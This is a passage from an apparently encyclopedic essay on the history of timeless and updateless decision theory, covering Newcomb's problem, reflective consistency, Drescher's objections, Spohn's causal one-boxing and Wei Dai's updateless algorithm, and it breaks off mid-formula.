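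Even a large survey would show only how people choose, not how they should. Yudkowsky gave the three one-boxers some credit because in both problems they chose what they would have wanted to commit to beforehand, unlike followers of EDT and CDT. Their answers are coherent in that respect, but a two-boxer would object that a choice made after the prediction does not need to match a commitment made before it.

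### Reflective consistency

A decision procedure is *reflectively consistent* if an agent who judges by its standards would not want to replace it with another. Yudkowsky cared about this property because he was interested in artificial intelligence that could rewrite its own program. A person who wishes she were a one-boxer may have no way to become one, but such an AI could become one by editing its code. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, he described such editing as an easy way to precommit, and concluded that an AI built to two-box would rewrite itself to one-box if it considered the problem in advance.

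Suppose such an AI follows CDT and expects to meet a perfect predictor tomorrow. Leaving its program alone will cause the box to be empty, and the AI will get $1,000. Adding an exception that makes it one-box in Newcomb's problem will cause the box to be full, and the AI will get $1,000,000. CDT recommends adding the exception, so anyone who gave an AI this theory could not rely on the AI to keep it.

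Yudkowsky acknowledged that an agent could avoid this result by valuing its way of thinking more than any prize. He mentioned that Isaac Asimov once said he would take only the box with the thousand dollars. But such an agent keeps its theory only because it is attached to it. An agent that wanted only money would want to change its theory.

If an AI expects to face a Newcomblike problem but does not know which one, it would need a general procedure for doing well in all of them rather than a single exception. Yudkowsky wanted to know whether anyone could specify such a procedure exactly. In the 2010 paper, he described a causal agent who resolves to handle every such problem as an agent with this procedure would, and so becomes that kind of agent.

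CDT does not quite support such a general resolution. If a predictor examined the AI yesterday and has already filled the box or left it empty, rewriting the program today cannot affect that prediction. By CDT, the AI should therefore rewrite itself to one-box only with predictors who examine it from now on. Yudkowsky acknowledged in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* that the result would still differ from his own theory, claiming that CDT would turn itself into "a crippled and inelegant form" of it. Self-modification is thus a better argument against keeping CDT than for adopting his replacement.

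Another objection, which Gauthier had also faced, is that a theory can be useful to adopt without being true. Yudkowsky himself gave an example. A powerful being shows a mother two boxes, one containing $1,000 and the other $2,000. The being can read her thoughts, and will kill her three-year-old daughter unless she takes the box that comes first in alphabetical order, and takes it for that reason rather than to save her daughter. If the mother could rewrite her own mind to choose this way, she should, but nobody would conclude that choosing alphabetically is more rational than considering consequences.

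So an agent can have good reason to abandon a decision procedure that has nothing wrong with it. To criticize CDT for reflective inconsistency, Yudkowsky had to show that Newcomb's problem, unlike the alphabetical boxes, is a fair test.

### Decision-determined problems

Two-boxers had said that the predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky agreed that a being could do this, for example by leaving the boxes of a theory's followers empty whatever they were going to choose. But one could invent such a being for any theory, including his own, so these cases cannot show which theory is best. The predictor in Newcomb's problem is different because it does not care how anyone reasons. It treats a person who takes one box because its label comes first in the alphabet the same as one who takes it after long thought.

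He called a problem *decision-determined* if its description, at every step, refers to nothing about the agent except what she chooses in the decisions she faces. In Newcomb's problem, her choice matters both when the predictor decides whether to fill the box and when she chooses. A decision-determined problem can also involve chance, such as a predictor who is right 90% of the time, as long as the chances are the same for everyone who would make the same choice.

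| Problem | What the outcome depends on | Decision-determined? |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Her choice, as predicted and as made | Yes |
| Newcomb's Soda | The flavour she eats and a random draw | Yes |
| Chewing gum and abscesses | Whether she chews, and her genes | No |
| Alphabetical boxes | How she reaches her choice | No |

Nozick's original version fails this test because the predictor also leaves the box empty for anyone who is going to choose at random. A person who takes one box after tossing a coin would do worse than one who takes it for a reason. Yudkowsky dropped this condition and assumed that the predictor can also foresee the coin toss.

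Parfit's hitchhiker is harder to classify. If the driver leaves the traveller in the desert, the traveller never has to decide whether to pay her, so the outcome seems to depend on a decision he does not face. A strict reading of the definition of decision-determined problems would then exclude this case. Yet Yudkowsky used it as his main evidence that these problems arise in ordinary life.

The definition refers to how a problem works because records of who did well can mislead. In Newcomb's Soda, people who would eat vanilla after either soda would average $501,000, which is $1,000 more than people who would eat chocolate after either. Yet people who eat chocolate leave with $900,000 on average and people who eat vanilla with $101,000, so the 2008 post's advice to look at who gets the most money would seem to favour chocolate. Yudkowsky made the same point with the example of a vaccine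 that has made everyone who tried it ill for a month. If they all share a gene that causes this reaction, someone who knows that she lacks the gene should ignore their experience.

To show what success on these problems would involve, he imagined an agent called Gloria. She knows how each decision-determined problem works, calculates the expected payoff for people who make each choice, and picks the choice with the highest. She one-boxes and eats vanilla. A causal agent called Randy tells her she would be $1,000 richer if she took both boxes. He assumes she must believe that her choice will fill the closed box, but she doesn't need to believe this. Yudkowsky pointed out that Gloria could be a short computer program that reads a description of the problem and compares the payoffs.

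No other agent can do better than Gloria on decision-determined problems, but this follows from how Yudkowsky defined her. No agent can do better than CDT on another class, which he called *action-determined* problems, where nothing depends on the agent's choice until she has acted. A causal theorist can say that only these problems are fair, because in them people are held responsible for what they have done and not for what somebody expects them to do. Yudkowsky admitted that this sounds just.

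Yudkowsky preferred the wider class mainly because it contains the narrower one. Gloria chooses as CDT recommends in every action-determined problem, so she does equally well there, and she does better in problems like Newcomb's. She also never pays to commit herself in advance. These advantages are a good reason to want to be like Gloria, but they do not settle whether her choice is rational once the box is full. At that point in the paper, Yudkowsky said he had not yet claimed that it was.

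Yudkowsky denied that the question matters only if perfect predictors exist. If other people respond even slightly to what an agent is going to do, CDT leaves that response out of her expected utilities. This often makes no difference to her choice. If a predictor is right 50.01% of the time, one-boxing raises the expected contents of the opaque box by only $200, which is less than the $1,000 she would give up. But when the agent is choosing an amount, such as how much money to put into a project, a small error can change which amount looks best.

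In a comment on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, the cryptographer Wei Dai described a problem outside the class. An agent must submit a program to play a prisoner's dilemma against programs that run TDT. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each TDT program has access to the program she submitted, but is equally likely to face that program or another TDT program.

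If she submits a CDT program, it will defect. A TDT program that cooperates then has an expected payoff of ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5. If it defects, any other TDT program it meets will also defect, so it gets 1. The TDT programs therefore cooperate, and hers gets 6. If she submits a TDT program instead, everyone cooperates and it gets only 5. So even a follower of TDT should submit a CDT program, and if she had to play the game herself, she should rewrite herself to defect.

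Yudkowsky replied that this was not a decision-determined problem, because the other programs respond both to what her program does and to how it would react to them. He had claimed reflective consistency only for problems in which other agents respond to the decision itself. He also wondered whether the TDT programs might do better to defect against anyone who submitted a CDT program, which would remove the reason to submit one, but he left this as an open problem. This exception is awkward for him because programs that can read one another's code resemble the self-modifying AI that had made him care about reflective consistency.

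## How did timeless decision theory treat a choice as the result of a calculation?

Under Yudkowsky's rule, an agent chooses as if she controlled the output of her calculation, so she has to work out what else would be different if that output were different. Yudkowsky used causal graphs for this, and he introduced the idea with an example that involves no choice.

### Two calculators

Yudkowsky imagines two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, that will both multiply 678 by 987 at five o'clock and display the answer. Someone has inspected both machines, transistor by transistor, but has not done the multiplication herself. A reliable source tells her that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, so for each display she gives each number a probability of 0.5.

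If the displays were independent, the probability of both showing 669,186 would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But she is sure that they will match, so for her it is 0.5. Her bets should reflect this. She might pay $1 for a ticket that wins $10 if the Mongolian display shows 669,186, and another $1 for one that wins $10 if the Neptunian display shows 669,168. She would not pay even ten cents for a ticket that wins $100 if both displays show those results, although someone who thought the displays were independent would value it at $25.

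This conflicts with a basic assumption of causal graphs, that once someone knows a common cause, learning one of its effects gives them no new information about the others. For example, someone who has read a letter learns nothing new about the copy sent to Venus by reading the copy sent to Mars. The calculators also have a common cause, the factory that made them, but their displays are still correlated for the woman even though she knows the calculators' complete physical state.

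She does not know the result of the multiplication. This is *logical uncertainty*, or uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has. Yudkowsky added a node to the graph for the unknown product, with an arrow to each display. The displays can be correlated because she has not observed this node. Once she learns the product, perhaps from her own calculator, any remaining doubts about one display, such as whether radiation has damaged a circuit, are independent of those about the other.

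The new node also works for unreliable machines. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky considered three calculators that multiply 123 by 456. If two show 56,088 and one shows 56,086, we infer that the answer is probably 56,088, as we might infer a temperature from several thermometers that disagree slightly.

Yudkowsky used a choice between two gambles to answer statisticians who would object that a product is a fixed number and cannot have a probability. In the first, you will be shot if the product is 669,186. In the second, you will be shot unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row, so you have a 15/16 chance of dying. He thought a sensible person who had not done the multiplication would choose the first, and in doing so would treat her uncertainty about the product much like a probability. He did not explain how to calculate such probabilities in general.

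### Why the node is not a physical cause

Yudkowsky used the graph to represent someone's uncertainty, so an arrow from a product to a display did not mean that the number physically lit up the screen. He claimed only that uncertainty about a calculation follows the same rules of dependence and screening off as uncertainty about a cause. He pointed out that people can make good predictions using a graph with a node for a calculator, even though fundamental physics contains no such object.

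This is a good answer if the graph is only for making predictions. But if the arrows represent uncertainty rather than influence, a causal theorist can ask why an agent should care about them when she *chooses*. Yudkowsky acknowledged that a person could use his graphs to work out probabilities without accepting his rule for making decisions. The calculator example therefore supports adding the node, but the rule needs a further argument.

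He used a version of Newcomb's problem in which the player, Andy, is a computer program. At seven in the morning, the predictor copies Andy, runs the copy, and fills the box or leaves it empty based on the copy's choice. Andy chooses at eight. Bob, a causal decision theorist, has watched a thousand such games. He treats each player and copy like the two calculators, so when he sees a player take one box, he correctly expects it to contain the million.

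When Bob himself then plays, he evaluates taking one box by cutting his act off from everything that led to it, and concludes that the box would still be empty. He is now using a different graph from the one that predicted the other games correctly. He is also imagining that the same calculation gives one answer when he does it and another when his copy does. Yudkowsky asked why Bob should think he is a special case.

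A causal theorist can reply that Bob wants to know what taking one box would achieve if everything else stayed the same, and is no longer trying to predict what he will do. Yudkowsky anticipated this reply and described how Bob might test it. If an outside force that the predictor had not foreseen pressed the one-box button for him, Bob would indeed get nothing.

Yudkowsky also admitted that his theory requires an agent to imagine impossible things. Her calculation has only one output, so any other output she considers is impossible. Hofstadter's argument for cooperation had the same difficulty. Yudkowsky answered that an agent who is still deliberating does not know which outputs are impossible, whereas Bob can already see that he and his copy cannot differ. This explains how she can compare the options without noticing a contradiction, but not what makes one account of an impossible supposition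 correct and another mistaken.

### The decision rule

Yudkowsky published a formula for TDT in August 2009, in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. With C for the calculation the agent is carrying out and R for the rest of the universe, she should choose the act A with the highest value of

T(A) = P([C outputs A] > O₁ | R) × u(O₁) + … + P([C outputs A] > Oₙ | R) × u(Oₙ)

As in Stalnaker's formula for CDT, the sign > stands for a counterfactual. Stalnaker's agent supposes that she performs an act, while Yudkowsky's supposes that her calculation has a certain output. She applies the formula as follows:

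1. Draw a causal graph of the situation, and add a node for the unknown output of her own calculation. Draw arrows from it to her act and to anything else that depends on the output, such as a simulation of her.
2. Take into account what she knows about the calculation's starting state, including her beliefs and desires.
3. Set the output to one of the available acts. Cut the arrows that lead into the output node, and recalculate everything that the arrows out of it reach.
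4. Work out the expected utility, and do the same for each of the other acts.
5. Output the act with the highest expected utility.

The calculation has to refer to itself, since C is the calculation that evaluates the formula. Yudkowsky proposed achieving this self-reference with a technique from the logician Kurt Gödel, which also makes it possible to write a program that prints its own text. The calculation works out what would follow if it had a given output. It does not have to run itself to find its actual output, which would lead to an endless loop.

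Yudkowsky (2009), in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, used an example from Drescher to explain why the third step cuts the arrows. An agent chooses among several numbered acts, each worth its own number, so act 6 is worth 6 and act 7 is worth 7. She knows she always picks the best act. If she supposes she picks act 6, she can infer that it must be worth at least 7, which is false. Cutting the arrows prevents this mistake because she no longer reasons backwards from her choice to the reasons she would have had for it.

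In the 2010 paper, Yudkowsky described the procedure in words but postponed the formal version because he wanted to add some steps related to Jeffrey's idea of ratification and thought he should first justify them with an example.

### Newcomb's problem and the lesion problem

In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the output node to the agent's act and to the prediction, and another runs from the prediction to the contents of the box. With a 99% accurate predictor, setting the output gives the same expected values as EDT, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, so an agent following TDT also takes one box. But the two theories give different answers in the smoking lesion problem. The lesion may affect the agent's desires, but no arrow runs from the output of her calculation to the lesion. Her desire to smoke may suggest that she has the lesion, but setting the output to smoking does not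 make that more likely, so she smokes.

The tickle defence also allows her to smoke, but it leads her to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, while TDT does not. Once she knows her own starting state, she knows what she can about the lesion, but she still does not know the output of her calculation, which the prediction depends on. In the same way, someone who inspects the calculators does not learn the product.

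A commenter on the 2009 post objected that an agent's desires might not reveal much about whether she has the gene. Perhaps everyone wants to smoke and the gene only strengthens the desire, so she cannot tell whether hers is the stronger kind. This is a fair objection to the claim that self-knowledge screens off the gene. But she should still smoke under TDT, because her probability of having the gene, whatever it is, is the same for both outputs.

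The chewing-gum case is more complicated, because Yudkowsky wanted to explain why gum-chewers would still tend to have the gene after everyone had read that gum protects them. He supposed that the gene changes how people make decisions, so that people without it follow EDT and avoid gum, while people with it use a different procedure and chew. The gene then affects which calculation a person carries out, but not the output of either calculation.

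Someone with the gene might think that if she avoided gum, she would probably not have the gene. Under TDT, she should instead suppose that everyone who uses her procedure avoids gum. Avoiding gum would then no longer be a sign of lacking the gene, and people with the gene would die 99% of the time instead of 89%, so she chews gum.

Under TDT, Parfit's hitchhiker also pays the driver. He already knows that she gave him a ride, but the ride depended on her prediction, which depended on the output of his calculation. So when he supposes that the output is to refuse, he recalculates what she would have done and finds that she would have left him in the desert. TDT agents reconsider even what they have already observed, which became important in Drescher's objection.

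### Calculations that are only similar

Yudkowsky claimed that the formula, given a correct graph, solved 95% of the Newcomblike problems he had seen in the literature. The main difficulty was drawing the graph. He acknowledged in 2009 that he had no complete method for cases where one calculation is only roughly correlated with another, or where one agent reasons about another without simulating her exactly.

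Most real predictions are of this kind, and some are very accurate. Yudkowsky gave the example of the young Gauss, whose teacher told him to add up the numbers from 1 to 100. Gauss found the answer, 5,050, without adding them one by one. A predictor might find a similar shortcut to Andy's decision. She could also simulate him in rooms of many colours other than the actual one, since wall colour should not affect his choice. If a shortcut provably gives the same answer as Andy's own calculation, the two can share a node.

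When a prediction was only probably right, as in the 99% example, Yudkowsky drew an arrow from the agent's calculation to the prediction and gave the arrow an error rate. He pointed the arrow this way because the predictor would predict something different if Andy's way of deciding were different, whereas changing her prediction would not change Andy. He called this reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc" and thought that causal graphs were the wrong tool for uncertainty about mathematics. The first statement in a chain of proofs already settles the last, even for someone who has not worked through the steps, whereas knowing the first event in a chain of causes usually leaves some doubt about the last.

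In an exchange under the 2009 post, Drescher considered which calculation an agent should regard as her own when another agent reasons similarly. He imagined playing a single prisoner's dilemma against Yudkowsky. They might share a general method for making decisions, but each wanted points for himself, so the shared method could not include either man's particular goal. Drescher was reluctant to identify himself with something so abstract. He preferred to think of himself as one physical person and to reason that if he cooperated, Yudkowsky would cooperate too.

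Drescher thought this was only a different way of stating TDT, but the choice of description can change the advice. If Drescher's calculation is "how to play against someone who reasons as I do", its output also determines what Yudkowsky does, and Drescher should cooperate. If it includes all of Drescher's memories and habits, nobody else carries it out, and he should defect unless there is some other link between the players. The formula doesn't specify how much detail to include in "this computation".

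Yudkowsky also discussed whether a few people who reason alike could gain by defecting, since their choices would affect only a small share of the other players. He noticed that if every small group reasoned this way, they would all be following the same argument and would therefore form one large group. He had no settled view on such cases, or on what happens when two agents each try to make their choice depend on the other's. He also left open counterfactual mugging, a problem that later led others to updateless decision theory.

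### Drescher's alternative

Drescher had suggested a more general approach, which he called *metacircular decision theory*. Theories of choice differ in which facts they hold fixed when an agent supposes that she acts differently. Drescher proposed that the agent should also choose which facts to hold fixed. She would compare different sets of facts, pick the set that leads to the best outcome, and repeat the comparison until her choice no longer changed.

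Yudkowsky objected that she would need a decision theory to make the first comparison, and that her choice of starting theory could affect the result. If she started with CDT, she would end up like the self-modifying AI, using CDT for predictions already made and TDT only for later ones. By her own standards, she would have no reason to change this mixture. So he regarded the proposal as a test of whether a theory is reflectively consistent, not yet as a complete theory.

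Drescher agreed that he had put it together too hastily. He called TDT more promising than any other decision theory he knew of, including his own. He raised his most serious objection to it six months later.

### The digit of pi

Drescher's *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, posted on LessWrong on 4 February 2010, responded to a suggestion by Yudkowsky about when one calculation depends on another. In the simplest case, a second calculation depends on a first if, supposing any particular output for the first, you could infer the exact output of the second.

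Drescher's counterexample was a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The predictor can infallibly tell whether the agent will take one box if she sees the million. A separate part of the predictor works out whether an extremely remote digit of pi is zero. The agent cannot calculate this digit, so she gives it a 10% chance of being zero. The predictor puts in the million if either the agent would take one box on seeing it or the digit is zero, but not both.

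| | The digit is zero | The digit is not zero |
|---|---|---|
| She would take one box | No million | Million |
| She would take both boxes | Million | No million |

Suppose she sees the million. She can infer that the digit is not zero if she takes one box, and that it is zero if she takes both. Yudkowsky's suggestion therefore implies that the digit depends on her choice. If she cared enough about the digit being zero, perhaps because she had bet a fortune on it, then under TDT she should take both boxes to make it zero, even though she has no control over the digits of pi.

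She can make the inference only because she has seen the million. Her choice and the digit together determine whether the million is there, so seeing it lets her infer one from the other. She should instead hold her beliefs about the digit fixed and recalculate the contents of the box, as the hitchhiker recalculates whether he would have got a ride. Leaving aside her bet, which her choice does not affect, the expected value is then $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. She should therefore take one box, but Yudkowsky's suggestion did not lead to that answer.

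In the discussion that followed, one commenter proposed that the agent's choice affects which digit the predictor selects. The reply was that the example works with any digit too remote for her to calculate. Another commenter thought the transparent-box problem was already incoherent, because no prediction would come true for an agent who took both boxes if she saw the million and only one if she did not. Drescher avoided this by specifying that the predictor considers only what the agent would do if she saw the million.

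Yudkowsky accepted that TDT would need an additional rule. If an agent learns a mathematical fact by observing something that depends on her decision, she should not treat that fact as fixed when she considers other decisions. He hoped the rule would follow from a more elegant principle, but he did not have one.

Drescher doubted that anyone could separate facts learned by observation from facts learned by reasoning. If a computer program proves a theorem and displays the result, a person who reads the screen observes a physical machine but also relies on a mathematical proof. He also asked why an agent who could already detect which calculations truly depend on one another would not simply use that ability to make her decision.

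Yudkowsky's additional rule gives the right answer about pi, but an agent can apply it only if she already knows what depends on her decision, which is what the original suggestion was supposed to determine. Drescher's example is artificial, but it shows that one calculation's output can be inferred from another's without depending on it, just as two events can be correlated without either causing the other.

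### Spohn's causal one-boxer

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn also reached one-boxing by changing the causal graph, but without adding calculations to it. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) wrote that he had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976 but had come to see the usual excuse for two-boxers' poverty as self-pitying. He presented a first version of the paper in April 2003, a month before Yudkowsky called for a timeless decision theory on the Extropians list.

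Spohn distinguished an act from the decision that causes it, meaning the agent's beliefs and desires as they lead her to form an intention. He thought other decision theorists had blurred the two. If the graph contains only the act, nothing connects it to the prediction, and the agent should take both boxes. But if the predictor detects her decision, that decision causes both the prediction and the act. She should then decide to take one box, because that decision has the best effects.

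Spohn illustrated this with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a scientist offers someone $10,000 if by midnight she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her feel awful for a few hours. A brain scanner checks her intention, and she gets the money whether or not she drinks. If she waits until noon to decide, she has no reason to drink, and if she foresees this, she cannot sincerely intend to. Spohn answered that she should make a firm decision before midnight and not reconsider it. That decision causes both the scanner's reading and her drinking the toxin.

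Eells had also put the decision into the graph, but he assumed that some unknown earlier cause influenced both the decision and the prediction. On that assumption, the tickle defence applies and the agent takes both boxes. Spohn's only change was to make the decision itself the common cause.

With this change, he still endorsed smoking in the lesion problem, because a gene causes both the cancer and the desire to smoke. But he thought that if the desire itself caused cancer, by some route other than smoking, a rational person would not have the desire and so would not smoke. This answer assumes that people can control their desires. Someone who still wanted to smoke would gain nothing by refraining, because the desire would cause cancer either way.

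Spohn regarded his view as a form of CDT because every arrow in his full graph stands for ordinary causation. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a later reply to him, also defends one-boxing, but it adds non-causal knowledge to the causal model, which brings it closer to Yudkowsky's approach.

Spohn's approach has the advantage of needing neither logical uncertainty nor impossible suppositions. However, a decision can cause a prediction only if the decision comes first, and people in Newcomb's problem usually hear about the boxes after the prediction has been made. Spohn replied that a rational person may have been committed to one-boxing all along without thinking about it, just as most people believe there are no polar bears in Africa without ever considering the question. He admitted that this might be the weak part of his account.

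The reply does not seem to help someone who is truly undecided when she reaches the boxes, because she has not yet made the decision that was supposed to cause the prediction. Yudkowsky avoids this difficulty by having his node stand for the result of her calculation, which a predictor can work out before she does.

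## Why did updateless decision theory stop updating on what the agent observes?

When an agent *updates* on an observation, she drops every possibility it rules out and scales up her probabilities for the rest. TDT changed how an agent compares her options but kept most of this step. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) removes it, so the agent picks the response that is best by her *prior* probabilities, the ones she had before she observed anything.

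Dai reached this idea mainly through problems other than Newcomb's. In *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012), he named ten problems, with Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma last. Several of the others involve people who cannot tell which of several copies they are, or the question of how to choose if every possible world exists. He also included logical uncertainty and the question of what a decision is. He had once considered the idea that nobody can change the quantum state of the universe, and that a person's decision only determines which branch of it her consciousness continues into.

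He mentioned in a comment that his interest went back to 1997, when he was wondering how people would handle probabilities once they could copy minds. He was not interested in AI then.

### Sleeping Beauty and the mailing lists

The first item on Dai's list is the *Sleeping Beauty problem*. Experimenters put a woman to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of it, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Some philosophers say 1/2, because she knew she would wake up and so has learned nothing. Others say 1/3, because if the experiment ran many times, a third of her awakenings would follow heads.

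Suppose that at each awakening she can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. If the ticket costs *c* dollars and she always buys, she loses *c* after heads and gains 2(1 − *c*) after tails. Her expected gain on Sunday is 1 − 1.5*c*, so she should plan to buy at any price below about 67 cents. If the experimenters honour only the ticket she buys on Monday, the limit is 50 cents. She can work out both limits by comparing plans using the probabilities she had on Sunday, without deciding how likely heads is when she wakes.

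Dai took years to get from these puzzles to a decision theory. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates his announcement of the everything-list, a mailing list where much of this discussion took place, to January 1998. A year later he proposed a way of assigning probabilities to being one observer rather than another, later known as UDASSA, but by 2007 he was arguing against it.

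Meanwhile, Dai had begun to write about choice as well as probability. In June 2002 he started a discussion titled "self-sampling assumption is incorrect". The assumption is that one should reason as if one were a random member of the set of all observers. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Dai later said that a message Hal Finney sent on 17 July came "pretty close" to some of the ideas behind TDT. In August Dai proposed a framework for making decisions across many universes. On 29 March 2006 he sent a message titled "proper behavior for a mathematical substructure", which he later called a "proto-UDT".

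### The absent-minded driver

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published a related puzzle in 1997. A driver will pass two motorway exits that look the same, and when he reaches the second, he won't remember passing the first. Taking the first exit is worth 0 to him, taking the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1.

He cannot plan to take only the second exit, because he cannot tell which one he is at. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. But he can do better by choosing at random. If he continues with probability *p* at each exit, his expected payoff is

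4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

This is highest when *p* is 2/3, which gives him 4/3.

Now he arrives at an exit. He always reaches the first and, under his plan, reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so he might give himself a 3/5 chance of being at the first. Let *q* be the probability with which he continues from here on. If he is at the first exit he can expect 4*q* − 3*q*², and if he is at the second he can expect 4 − 3*q*. His expected payoff is then

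3/5 × (4*q* − 3*q*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*q*)

which is highest when *q* is 1/3. So updating appears to tell him to abandon his plan, although he knew all along that he would arrive at an exit. A driver who continues with probability 1/3 throughout gets only 1 on average. He might notice that his new habit changes how likely he is to be at the first exit, and correct for this repeatedly. He would then settle on continuing with probability 4/9, which is worth about 1.19 and still less than the original plan.

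The calculation is wrong because it counts the second exit twice, once as a place he may reach later and once as a place he may already be. One way to avoid this is to assume that his current choice affects only the exit he is at, and that he will continue with probability 2/3 at the other. Continuing and exiting then both have an expected payoff of 1.6, so he has no reason to change his plan.

The case therefore causes trouble for a driver who updates on where he is and also thinks, as Yudkowsky and Dai did, that he is deciding the output of one calculation everywhere it runs, but it does not show that updating is always a mistake. Dai kept the idea of a shared calculation and stopped having the agent update on what it observes.

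### Counterfactual mugging

A few months before Dai published his theory, Vladimir Nesov described a case in which updating costs the agent money for reasons unrelated to memory. In *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a perfectly honest being called Omega, which can predict what people would do, tosses a fair coin. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks the agent for $100. Omega explains that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given her $10,000, but only if she would have paid the $100 after tails. She had never heard of the game before the toss.

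Before the toss, an agent who would pay has an expected gain of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, compared with $0 for one who would refuse. If the agent had known about the offer in advance, she would gladly have signed a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if she refused. But once she has seen tails, paying only makes her $100 poorer.

Nesov ruled out two easier reasons to pay. The agent will never meet Omega again, so paying cannot earn her a reward next time. The coin also lands the same way in nearly all branches of quantum mechanics, so almost no other version of her collects the $10,000.

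Counterfactual mugging resembles Von Korff's story of the beggar and the god. It also resembles Parfit's hitchhiker, but TDT treats those two cases differently. The hitchhiker pays because his ride depended on his output. In counterfactual mugging, Omega's prediction depends on the agent's output, but the coin does not. She therefore holds the coin fixed at tails when she compares her options, and after tails Omega gives her nothing, regardless of what it predicted. Paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, so she refuses.

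CDT and EDT also recommend refusing. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* lists TDT's answer as seemingly undefined, but adds that Yudkowsky favoured paying if Omega makes the offer repeatedly, since paying would then improve the agent's chances in the next round. That reason does not apply to Nesov's version, which happens only once.

In a November 2009 post, Dai connected the case to the absent-minded driver problem. He discussed axioms by the economist Paolo Ghirardato that an agent's preferences satisfy exactly when she maximises expected utility and updates in the standard way. According to Timelines Wiki, one of these axioms fails in both problems, which gave Dai a reason to look for a theory without updating.

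### Dai's algorithm

Dai had already described such a theory in August. He wrote in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) that Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish TDT soon, so he had combined ideas from the forum with some of his own. He asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S, which has access to its own code. S receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. It chooses Y by working out what would follow if it returned Y on input X.

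When S returns Y on input X, the most direct consequence is that every program that runs S on X receives Y. The output also has logical consequences for how other programs run, such as those using a different algorithm that always gives the same output as S, or one that returns only the first part of S's output. Dai treated the physical universe as another program containing S. An agent who wants to improve the world therefore wants the programs that might be her world to run in certain ways.

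She does not know exactly how they will run, since that would require her to work out all the logical consequences of her choice. Dai assumed that she has a "mathematical intuition" that supplies the probabilities. Tyrrell McAllister later restated the theory formally, and in McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, the rule is to return the output Y with the highest value of

EU(Y) = M(X, Y, H₁) × u(H₁) + … + M(X, Y, Hₙ) × u(Hₙ)

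Each H is a complete account of how all the programs might run. M, the mathematical intuition, gives the probability of H if S returns Y on input X.

Nothing in this formula removes a program from consideration because of what the agent has seen. For counterfactual mugging, Dai wrote a short program in which the agent starts with $100 and meets either side of the coin with equal probability. (He had Omega ask for money after heads instead of tails.)

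| | She is asked to pay | She may get the prize | Expected balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| She would pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| She would refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

She therefore pays. Omega does not have to be a perfect predictor. Paying costs her $100 if the coin lands one way and could bring her $10,000 if it lands the other, so it is worthwhile if it raises by more than one percentage point the chance that Omega predicts she will pay.

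It may seem that an agent who never updates cannot learn anything, but Dai showed with another example why she can. An urn contains five red and five white balls. The agent draws them one by one, and before each draw she states a probability that the ball will be red. Her score is higher the more probability she gave to the colour that appears. Suppose the first ball was red. Her answer to the input "one red ball so far" affects only the runs in which the first ball was red, which are half of all runs. In 4/9 of those the second ball is also red. If she answers *q*, the part of her expected score that depends on *q* is

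½ × [4/9 × log *q* + 5/9 × log(1 − *q*)]

This is highest when *q* is 4/9. Updating would give the same answer, because it would only remove the ½, which multiplies everything and so does not change which *q* is best.

UDT agrees with ordinary updating whenever the agent's response to an observation matters only in the possibilities where she makes that observation. This condition fails in counterfactual mugging because her response to tails also matters if the coin lands heads.

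The same approach handles Drescher's example about the digit of pi. A UDT agent who sees the million does not conclude anything about the digit before choosing, so she leaves the thousand without needing Yudkowsky's extra rule.

But Dai obtained this result by assuming the part Yudkowsky had found hardest. The mathematical intuition has to determine what else would be different if S gave another output, and Dai described no way to build one. He called logical uncertainty an open problem, along with the translation of human preferences into preferences about programs.

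One commenter on the 2012 list doubted that there was a deep problem. An engineer whose controller moves two robot arms treats their movement as one variable, and the commenter saw no reason to treat it differently if two identical controllers each moved an arm. This works when the engineer has wired up the copies himself, but it is less helpful when the agent has to discover which things in the world are computing her decision.

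### Choosing a whole policy

In February 2010 Dai found a case that his algorithm handled badly. Omega tells an agent that it has just copied her and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Each copy learns her own number and must choose option A or B without talking to the other. If they choose different options, each gets $10. Otherwise they get nothing.

Copy 1 considers what would follow if her algorithm returned A on the input "1". There are two simple possibilities:

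1. Copy 2 would also choose A. By symmetry, if copy 1 chose B, copy 2 would choose B. Both options are then worth nothing.
2. Copy 2 would choose B. By symmetry, if copy 1 chose B, copy 2 would choose A. Both options are then worth $10, so copy 1 may as well choose A. But copy 2 can reason in the same way and also choose A, and they get nothing.

Dai's solution was to have the agent choose a policy, which here means an act for each number she might see. She picks the best policy before she considers her own number, then takes the act the policy assigns to that number.

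| Policy | Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | $0 |
| 2 | B | B | $0 |
| 3 | A | B | $10 |
| 4 | B | A | $10 |

Policies 3 and 4 are equally good, but both copies run the same algorithm, so they break the tie the same way. If they pick policy 3, copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B.

Dai called the new version UDT1.1 and the old one UDT1. In McAllister's notation, the agent now looks for the policy f with the highest value of

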